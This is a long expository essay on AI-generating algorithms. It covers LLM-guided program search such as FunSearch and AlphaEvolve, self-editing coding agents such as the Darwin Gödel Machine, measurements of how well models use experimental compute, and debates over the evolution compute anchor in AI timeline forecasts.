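Self-copying and correct answers evolved together, though not smoothly. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, so as they spread, they wiped out programs that could solve problems. Later replicators needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved problems recovered and grew. A search that scored the first replicators by their answers would have registered only a setback.

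Success depended heavily on how the programs were grouped. A population working alone on one hard polynomial consistently failed, even when Cicala and colleagues rewarded partial progress. Programs reliably solved hard polynomials only when different grids had different problems and about one interaction in twenty could involve a program from anywhere. Solutions to easy problems then served as starting points for hard ones, as POET's transfers had done for walking. This too favours the missing-ingredient view, since giving an isolated population more time did not produce the same result.

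Another experiment removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, along with the instructions most similar to it. Programs that had problems to solve consistently evolved a replacement, a loop that copies one byte at a time. Without problems, the loop spread so slowly that it still hadn't taken over after ten million rounds. Anyone who stopped that run early would have reported a plateau, even though the search was only slow. More compute might eventually have let the loop take over, but it took over much sooner when the programs had problems to solve.

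## Language models as the search operator

The programs in those soups changed through random mutation and by overwriting one another, and most of the changes were useless. A language model trained on code can propose changes that a programmer might make, so far more of the candidates are worth testing. Some searches that once took a million candidates now take thousands or fewer. But the model learned from human work what a sensible change looks like, so how much these searches save depends on whether that work is counted.

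### From a million candidates to a few hundred

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a 300-million-parameter language model trained on programmers' edits from GitHub, each paired with a short message describing it. Given a program and a message, the model writes an edit that fits the message.

One test used a short function that adds four bits and takes the remainder after dividing by two, with up to five bugs added to it. Random mutation never fixed all five bugs at once in 100,000 attempts, but the language model sometimes did. If a random change had a one-in-twenty chance of repairing any particular bug, the chance of repairing all five together would be (1/20)^5, or about one in three million. The model does better because its corrections are not independent. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables, and an edit that corrects one name is likely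 to correct the others too. Most of the drop in the model's success rate came with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

The main experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* evolved programs that build walking robots out of weights and springs. The outer loop kept the best robot for each of 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass, and tested 1,024,000 candidates per run. Most runs filled nearly all the combinations starting from a single crude hand-written robot, although the language model had not been trained on programs of this kind.

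*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system applied to open problems in mathematics. FunSearch repeatedly shows a language model two earlier programs in order of score and asks for a better one, which a separate program then scores. With about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any set previously known. People had written most of the program that builds the set, and the search changed only the rule for choosing which point to add next.

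AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code instead of ten or twenty. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, gives them more feedback on earlier attempts, and drops weak candidates after a few easy tests. These changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. AlphaEvolve also does better as its models improve, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger models.

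The thousandfold drop in samples did not necessarily reduce the total compute. FunSearch needed tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, so a million of them would take up to 330,000 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours per candidate, so 3,000 candidates would take 300,000 compute-hours, possibly on faster chips. Better proposals therefore let researchers attempt problems whose tests would have needed too much compute before.

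*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source successors, including ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025. ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 samples to find a record packing of 26 circles in a square, partly because it rejected near-duplicates before testing them. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a rival system did better than ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget, so one low sample count is weak evidence of which method is most efficient in general.

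| System | Candidates per search | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution through Large Models | 1,024,000 | Simulated walking robots |
| FunSearch | About 10^6 | Mathematical constructions and packing rules |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | Mathematics, chip design, data-centre software |
| ShinkaEvolve | About 150 | Packing circles in a square |

These systems worked on different problems, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from better models. All four need a program that scores each candidate.

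### Letting a model judge what is interesting

POET and its successors choose environments by whether an agent can learn from them, but a learnable environment can still be pointless. For example, an agent that has learned to collect three pieces of wood can make measurable progress at collecting four, then five, without learning anything important.

OMNI, which Clune and his collaborators introduced in 2023, tracks which tasks the agent is improving at. It then uses a language model as a second filter to pick the tasks that are interestingly different from those the agent has already mastered. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing tasks by learning progress alone.

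OMNI-EPIC (2024) also has the model write the environments. The model takes as input tasks that agents have solved or failed, describes a new task, and then programs the simulated world and the reward. A further check discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, and the outcome goes into the archive that guides the next proposal. Because the environments are ordinary code, the search isn't limited to a fixed list of obstacles, whereas the original POET's was.

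Judging needs little compute. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word or word fragment needs about 10^14 FLOP to read and judge a 500-word description. That is a tenth of the compute for one full evaluation of the toy robot, but a negligible part of the compute for training a large agent. The harder problem is that the model's standard for what is interesting comes from human writing. This helps a search avoid tasks that people would find dull, but it may also rule out odd-looking tasks that would have been useful steps.

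### An agent that edits its own code

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a progression from these systems to agents that rewrite their own improvement process. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version of this idea in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

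Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a finished language model and the ordinary code around it, often called a scaffold, which contains its tools, its instructions and the order in which it works. The search starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
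2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, up to 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents then attempt another 140.
4. If the child still works, it joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

After the search had produced 80 new agents, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have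 discarded them.

The new scaffolds also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model than the one used in the search, the starting agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Two simplified versions of the system did worse, one in which the original agent made all the edits and one in which the search kept only the latest agent. Each version produced the same number of agents, but the simplified runs cost only about $10,000 each, so some of the full system's advantage may come from using more than twice as much computation.

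Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents fixed. No candidate trained a network, so the search had no inner loop in the usual sense. Testing an agent meant running a model someone else had already trained, which is the main reason it cost hundreds of dollars instead of millions.

If choosing among 80 single-parent candidates works like keeping the better half, the information bound for selection limits its contribution to about 80 bits, enough for roughly ten characters of code. Nearly everything else in the new scaffolds came from the model, including what it could work out from the test logs.

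### Better choices of parent, edit and test

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, changed how the search picks parents. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The new system therefore pools results across the agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

clade score = tasks solved by the clade ÷ tasks attempted by the clade

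Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its children solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 25 of 50 and its children solve 65 of 100. A scores higher on its own, but A's clade (A and its children) scores 33 percent and B's scores 60 percent, so the search usually builds on B. The search also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a weak one early. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the clade score as an approximation to the ideal Gödel machine.

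*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improves the edits themselves by comparing an agent's attempts at different tasks, or different agents' attempts at the same task. Earlier systems usually show the editor one failed attempt at one task. Suppose that task depends on five parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. With no other information, the editor has a one-in-five chance of picking the right part. If the same fault also caused a failure on a second task that shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. The comparisons need no extra tests because they use existing records.

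This method raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent without changing its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9 percent with the same scaffold. Both scores are far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7 percent, but much of the difference comes from starting with a better model.

The tests can also improve during a search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) evolves code reviewers alongside the agents whose code they grade. The search keeps one reviewer for a while so that scores remain comparable. A challenger replaces it only if it does better on examples with known answers, and the search then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, an agent evolved this way and built on GPT-6 Astra solved 82.1 percent of unseen tasks, compared with 75 percent for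 a version of the Huxley method with fixed tests and the same search budget.

The original Darwin machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent can edit. Besides programming, they tested the system on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for a walking robot. Its predictions were 71 percent accurate, compared with 63 percent for a hand-built reviewer. The original Darwin machine typically scored zero on both tasks.

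They then applied improvement procedures from these runs to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred procedures typically raised accuracy from 0 to 63 percent, while the original procedure typically produced no gain. This is good evidence that a search can improve its own methods, but the size of the gain is misleading because the starting agents scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. When everything remained editable for 200 rounds, agents with transferred procedures reached 64 percent and agents starting from scratch reached 61 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The transferred procedures sped up early progress but may not have raised the accuracy the search could eventually reach.

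### How well models spend experimental compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how much compute a language model and a human expert need for their experiments. This matters for AI-GAs because Clune conceded in 2019 that the manual path, in which people design AI piece by piece, uses compute more efficiently.

TasteVal has eight unpublished tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs every experiment on a single H100, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time and at most 120 hours overall.

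Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the baseline. The experts could read up on the field beforehand but could not use AI to design experiments. A model that reaches the baseline's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. For the leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but progress in how far they surpass it has not sped up to match.

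On these small tasks, the manual path no longer has an advantage in compute. But a multiplier of 2.3 is much less than an order of magnitude, and it comes from comparing models with experts. TasteVal did not test random mutation or evolutionary search, so it can't show how many fewer candidates an outer loop would need with a language model than with blind search.

The multiplier also leaves out the compute used to run the language model. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time at $2.50 an hour. Forty hours of chip time cost $100, so at least $182 went on running the language models. Generating and carrying out the proposals therefore cost more than the experiments, but the whole attempt was still far cheaper than an expert's, which averaged $9,123. More reasoning may also reduce the number of experiments needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0,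 keep reasoning between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, although the multiplier's rise was within the margin of error.

An outer loop could skip a test if a model could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 real experiments. Compared with simply guessing that the score would match the previous one, the best models eliminated about half of the error that wasn't due to random variation. If the trend continues, models will eliminate 90 percent of that error by about October 2030.

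The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, which work on general AI may not offer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also used very little compute. Forty hours on an H100 is about 6×10^19 FLOP, roughly a nine-millionth of the largest known training run. Everyone was also given a problem to solve, while an AI-GA has to decide which problems are worth working on.

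Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less evidence of good judgement when models had to choose experiments before seeing any results. Six models proposed 415 experiments based on seven recent papers and ranked them, and a separate system attempted them all. Model judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat taking the first experiment on the list. This is compatible with the TasteVal finding, because TasteVal let models adjust after every result. Together, the two findings suggest that a language model makes a better search operator when it gets frequent feedback than when it has to choose experiments in advance.

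### What the search costs if the training counts

A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine takes little compute. At $2.50 an hour, the $22,000 it cost would rent one H100 for 8,800 hours, or about a year, which is about 1.3×10^22 FLOP. The search probably used less, because the price of using a model also covers staff, other overheads and profit.

Training the language model took far more compute than the search. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the edits, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, which is at least 1,500 times as much as the search. The largest known training run used about 40,000 times as much as the search. These figures exclude the failed experiments that developers run before the final training run.

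The model in turn depends on human writing. Large language models now train on more than 10^13 words and word fragments. If people wrote one per second, with brains that perform 10^15 FLOP/s, the writing alone took

10^13 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^28 FLOP,

twenty times the largest known training run. The writers also had to learn what they wrote about, mostly from earlier people. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and at 10^24 FLOP per life their brains performed at most about 10^35 FLOP. Evolution had to produce those brains first, and Cotra's estimate for that is 10^41.

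| What the total includes | FLOP | Who needs to know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search alone | At most about 10^22 | Someone who can already use a trained model |
| The search and the model's training | 2×10^25 to 5×10^26 | A company that has human data but no model |
| The search, the training, human culture and evolution | About 10^41 | Someone who wants to know whether intelligence can come from scratch with less computation than evolution used |

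The first two totals matter for forecasting what a company can do in 2026, because evolution and culture have already happened and copying a text takes almost no compute. The second total overstates the compute attributable to any single search, since millions of other users share the model. A developer does not have to supply the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution. But this does not mean that the Darwin Gödel Machine reduced evolution's compute by 19 orders of magnitude, because it started after nearly all of that work had been done.

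Less computation than the total of 10^41 could also have produced the training data, because most of that total comes from worms and other small animals that contributed nothing to human writing. A search from scratch might need far less, but searches that begin with a language model provide almost no evidence of how much it would need.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution". Pretraining gives a network a starting point for reinforcement learning, much as evolution gives an animal a brain that is ready to learn. He described it as the version of evolution that is practical with present technology, and added that models, unlike animals, arise by imitating what people have put on the internet. The comparison explains why a language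 model is such a useful starting point, but pretraining is not an independent rerun of evolution, because it relies on text from people who are already intelligent.

### An AI-GA or a mixture

Clune is an author of both *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents*, and the 2025 paper presents its system as progress towards AI-generating algorithms. There is a good case for this, because the system keeps an archive of varied candidates, builds on some that look unpromising, and produces designs its authors did not write. Clune also never required an AI-GA to start from nothing, and was willing to supply neural networks at the outset.

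But the self-modifying agents don't fully search any of his three pillars. People designed the underlying network's architecture and training algorithm, and in most experiments they also chose the tasks. The search rewrites the code around the trained network. Other systems cover a single pillar, as OMNI-EPIC does with environments. No published system searches all three together and produces a general learner.

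People also do much of the work of guiding the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which goals, constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A count of AlphaEvolve's samples does not include this part of the search. FunSearch likewise did better when people wrote most of the program in advance.

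These systems are best described as a mixture of the manual path and an AI-generating algorithm. The model and the tests come from the manual path, and an outer loop makes some of the decisions that engineers used to make. This mixture may well be the fastest way to general AI, but it doesn't test Clune's original prediction about a search that starts largely from scratch.

### Whether the search can outgrow its model

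A search can find things that its language model would not produce in a single attempt. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on the best known construction in about 20 percent of them. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since improved a program that corrects DNA-sequencing errors, cutting mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. These results were not in the training data. The model proposed plausible changes, and testing them showed which ones worked, information the model lacked.

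The gains from rewriting a scaffold seem to have limits. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, the evolved scaffold improved GPT-6 Astra's score by 13 percentage points when the model did little reasoning, by 9 when it did a moderate amount, and by less than 3 when it did a lot. With more reasoning, the model could apparently do much of what the scaffold added. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists "agent framework saturation" as an important negative result for SICA, an earlier agent that edits its own code.

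Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model assess 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and it found none with a major component that was missing from the existing literature. A check of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts found none either. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so a short project on one chip may give little reason to invent anything. Models have begun to change the methods they borrow, which they rarely did before GPT-5.6 Sol.

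The strongest reason to expect a limit is that the model's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing permanent from the search. Lehman and colleagues tried to get around this in 2022 by training their model further on the edits that had succeeded, and it became much better at proposing new ones. AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on, by about 1 percent. On a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, that would save 5×10^24 FLOP, several hundred times what the Darwin Gödel Machine could have used.

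An agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its language model and then train a successor. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the compute required. If each of their 80 candidates had required training a model the size of GPT-4, the search would have taken 1.6×10^27 FLOP, more than the 10^27 that a leading company can devote to one large project in 2026. Training small models instead would take far less compute, but the results might not carry over to large ones.

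## What the evolution comparison is worth in forecasts

Cotra estimated evolution's computation to forecast "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She looked for the year when a developer could afford the FLOP needed to train such a system. The evolution anchor is the largest requirement she considered, so it matters most for the late end of the forecast.

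### How the figure enters a forecast

Training becomes affordable in the first year when

FLOP required with 2020 methods ÷ algorithmic savings since 2020 ≤ money spent × FLOP per dollar.

According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and she expected it to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country.

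The required FLOP was much harder to estimate, so Cotra spread her probability over six comparisons with biology.

| Comparison | Median requirement | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human lifetime, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 FLOP | 10% |
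| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3×10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to decades | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| All animal nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

She therefore thought it about 90 percent likely that evolution's total compute, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020. Each weight applies to a wide range of values. The range for evolution extends many orders of magnitude below 10^41 because she saw a substantial chance that far less compute would be enough.

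Cotra was confident partly because AI had progressed in vision and movement, and partly because there were obvious ways to improve on natural selection. She also pointed out that 10^41 FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. That would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of the time, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident such a run would fail, since few had considered one. She thought a 25 percent chance of failure was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50 percent.

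The appeal to size is the weakest of these reasons, because a lack of grounds to predict failure is not a reason to predict success. Cotra's 90 percent estimate also depends on the assumption that the necessary data and training environments are available. An AI-GA has to generate its own environments, so its total compute could exceed 10^41 FLOP even if Cotra is right.

Cotra gave the last 10 percent of probability to the case where even evolution's total compute is too little, and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century. Her model therefore gives no arrival date if the compute needed exceeds the evolution anchor.

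Cotra regarded the calculation as a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI would take. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, quotes her reasoning in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). She argued that by the time one brute-force route becomes affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. She therefore expected her model to give too low a probability for distant years such as 2075. For years as close as 2025, she expected it to give too high a probability, because data, testing or regulation could hold developers back even if they could afford the compute. She ended up treating the result as a rough central estimate.

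Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives that result in *Biological Anchors* (2022) as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The evolution anchor has little effect on the median date. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, would cut its weight to 3 percent because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. If the evolution anchor contributed nothing to the 47 percent chance that Cotra's model gave for 2050, the anchors that need less compute, which have 80 percent of the weight, supplied all of it. Sharing the seven points cut from the evolution anchor among them in proportion would raise the chance to 47 × 87/80, or 51 percent, and make the median about three years earlier.

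### When 10^41 FLOP would become affordable

A large project in 2026 can use about 10^27 FLOP, which is 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports, based on Epoch's data, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result 3.0-fold each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude.

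| Algorithmic savings counted | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | 3.6-fold | 25 | 2052 |
| From the end of 2026 | 14 | 10.7-fold | 14 | 2040 |
| From 2020 | 11 | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2037 |

The last row follows Cotra's method, since she treated 10^41 FLOP as the requirement with 2020 algorithms. But the threefold yearly saving comes mostly from language models that learn from human text. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve for a search that starts from scratch, and there is no strong reason to expect the same rate. For an AI-GA that starts from scratch, the first row may be more accurate.

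At these rates, even large errors in the estimate of evolution's computation change the date little. Replacing 10^41 with Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound of 2×10^40 would make the second date eight months earlier. If evolution's success on Earth was so lucky that a rerun would need a million times as much compute, the date would be only about six years later.

All three dates assume that growth continues for more than a decade, and the energy required makes that very doubtful. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs at most 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10^12 FLOP per joule is a reasonable round figure for today's chips. Evolution's total would then take

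10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 joules.

The world uses about 6×10^20 joules a year, so this is roughly 170 million years of present energy use. It is also about 18,000 years of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Even if the search's algorithms improved as fast as language-model algorithms have, the search would still be impractical in 2040. It would need about 4×10^34 FLOP, which on today's chips would take 60 years of the world's present energy use. Running it on 1 percent of one year's energy would require chips about 6,000 times as efficient. If chip efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed for computation per dollar, it would improve only about 43-fold by 2040.

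Spending more wouldn't help much either. A search of 10^27 FLOP uses about $640 million worth of Colossus 2's working life. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost $6×10^22, about 500 million times the world's annual economic output.

Even an ideal conventional computer would need 50 to 500 years of the world's present energy use to perform 10^41 FLOP. This range assumes that erasing a bit takes Landauer's minimum at room temperature, about 3×10^-21 joules, and that each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, as in Erdil's estimate from sunlight. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built a large one.

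With 1 percent of the world's energy for a year, today's chips could perform about 6×10^30 FLOP. A search as large as evolution's would have to use about ten orders of magnitude less energy to fit within that amount. More efficient hardware could provide perhaps five or six of those ten before ordinary chips reached Landauer's limit. The rest would have to come from doing less computation, with fewer candidates, shorter tests or smaller networks.

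### Whether evolution's total is relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thinks forecasters should ignore the number. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he recalls that in about 2006 someone calculated that all brains before modern humans had performed some 10^43 operations, and concluded that general AI was far off. Yudkowsky called the total "not a relevant fact".

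Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from biological computation with forecasting it from the brain's power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about how each uses computation.

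In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Evolution provides one data point, the hardware needed by a process with no such knowledge. Because knowledge rarely shrinks, anyone could have predicted that the 2006 estimate was too high without knowing which better method would come along.

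This is a good argument against using evolution's total as a best guess, but a much weaker one against using it as an upper bound. If the estimate is predictably too high, the real requirement is probably lower. The comparison with 20 watts also fails for an upper bound. A computer might need far more than 20 watts to match a brain, so the brain's power use doesn't limit the computer's. But Cotra was trying to estimate the operations a computer would need to reproduce what neurons do, so her figure should already include a computer's inefficiency at imitating neurons. The figure could still be too low if she left out details of neurons that matter, or if evolution on Earth was unusually lucky.

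Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. She had allowed for AI that arrives by a quite different method, and Karnofsky suspected that the person in 2006 had also meant the number as an upper bound. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* explains why he found the framework useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He conceded that the framework gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

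In his dialogue, Yudkowsky answers the argument about upper bounds by doubting that the method Cotra had in mind would work at any scale. He expected a scaled-up GPT model to level off not far above GPT-3. AI has since gone far beyond that level, but developers also changed the training methods, so this was not a clean test of his prediction. His doubt applies less to the evolution anchor than to the anchors based on neural networks, because evolution has worked at least once.

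Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the selection effect, argued that evolution's total compute, combined with fossil evidence about how lucky Earth was, mostly rules out extremely high estimates of what general AI needs. Because engineers have known advantages over evolution, he would start lowering the probability of compute requirements some way below that total. He would then spread the remaining probability fairly evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude.

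An upper bound used this way can move a forecast date earlier. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, and considers each of the 14 orders of magnitude equally likely. If compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, developers will cross 5.6 orders of magnitude in ten years, which gives a 40 percent chance of success within the decade. If the upper bound were 10^47, the same growth would give a 28 percent chance. That growth would be difficult to sustain, because at today's efficiency a search at the end of the decade would take more than half of the world's annual energy use.

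However, the even spread is a judgement, and it makes sense only for someone with little other evidence. A forecaster who can see AI systems approaching the required abilities knows more about where in the range the answer lies.

### Whether people will write the learning algorithm themselves

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, gives another reason to set the evolution anchor aside. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues that people will design the inner learning algorithm, so nobody will need an outer loop on evolution's scale.

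Byrnes thinks automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is a good example, because it has to cover the shapes and colours of many objects and can be tested thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm is the reverse, because a single test can occupy a large computer for weeks, but the algorithm may rest on a few simple principles, such as following gradients and assuming that things seen once will probably appear again.

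The length of each test also limits how much information an outer loop can gain. If a candidate algorithm has to build a common-sense understanding of the world from scratch, Byrnes expects one evaluation to take at least weeks or months, and quite possibly more than a year. In any reasonable time, the loop would gain only dozens of bits, enough to adjust the settings of a human design. Rather than wait decades for it to do more, programmers would look at each result, work out what had gone wrong and fix the algorithm themselves.

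The information bound for selection supports his view, since even a thousand human-length lives could yield at most about 2,000 bits. But the bound applies only to selection, and a gradient computed through a candidate's lifetime can provide information about every parameter of the learning rule at once.

Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by search to run more slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude. To sort a list, a network might use a huge number of matrix multiplications, while a programmer who knew the list had to be sorted would use an ordinary sorting routine. A commenter on the essay thought the slowdown would be well under tenfold, because designers can choose networks whose operations suit their chips, but neither the commenter nor Byrnes measured it.

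Byrnes wrote that an automated search had never discovered any learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that Byrnes had ignored Clune's AI-GAs and much research on evolving learning algorithms. One of Gwern's examples was a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects its earlier predictions using later ones.

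Byrnes answered that people had done nearly all the design work in that example too. The search chose a loss function, the formula an agent tries to minimise, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits of information. The researchers had deliberately built a search space that included temporal-difference learning, and a programmer would still have to write thousands of lines of code around the result. He accepted that outer loops would probably contribute to general AI. He also accepted that a few more searches might be enough to reach it, but he doubted they would be.

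DeepMind's DiscoRL has since weakened part of Byrnes's case, his view that no automated search had discovered a state-of-the-art learning algorithm from scratch. Its rule is also harder to read than a short formula. But people designed the agents, the form of the rule and the gradient method that trained it. Byrnes's point about slow evaluations still holds for candidate algorithms that need years of experience.

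Language models raise a problem for the distinction. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 can read an article and then answer questions using what it learned. Gradient descent produced that ability without anyone writing an algorithm for it. Byrnes replied that this wasn't the right kind of learning for general AI, because the model could not keep building on its knowledge without further training.

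The same commenter thought slow progress in meta-learning was a reason to raise the estimate for a fully automated approach from about 10^28 to about 10^33 operations. This was only a guess, but even the higher figure is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, which shows how far the anchor can be from the expectations of someone who takes outer loops seriously.

If Byrnes is right, the evolution anchor could still be a valid upper bound on the compute needed, but for a method nobody will use. Forecasters would then do better to estimate how much compute a well-designed learner needs during its own training.

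### How the forecast fared

In a 2026 retrospective, Alexander credits Cotra with getting most of the method right. AI improved largely because developers used more compute, and she roughly predicted how fast spending would rise and prices would fall. But he considers her median of about 2050 no longer plausible, and most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected progress on a transformative system to be harder. The later data showed algorithmic efficiency growing by 200 percent a year instead of 30 percent. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old image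 task, while much larger ones remained at the frontier.

Cotra's model and a 2023 version by Tom Davidson also underestimated compute growth, by a smaller amount, and in total they had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. By coincidence, 3.6-fold was the actual growth in compute alone. Over six years the difference compounds to a factor of about 700. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

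The evolution anchor did not cause the late date. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but the difference does not affect his argument.

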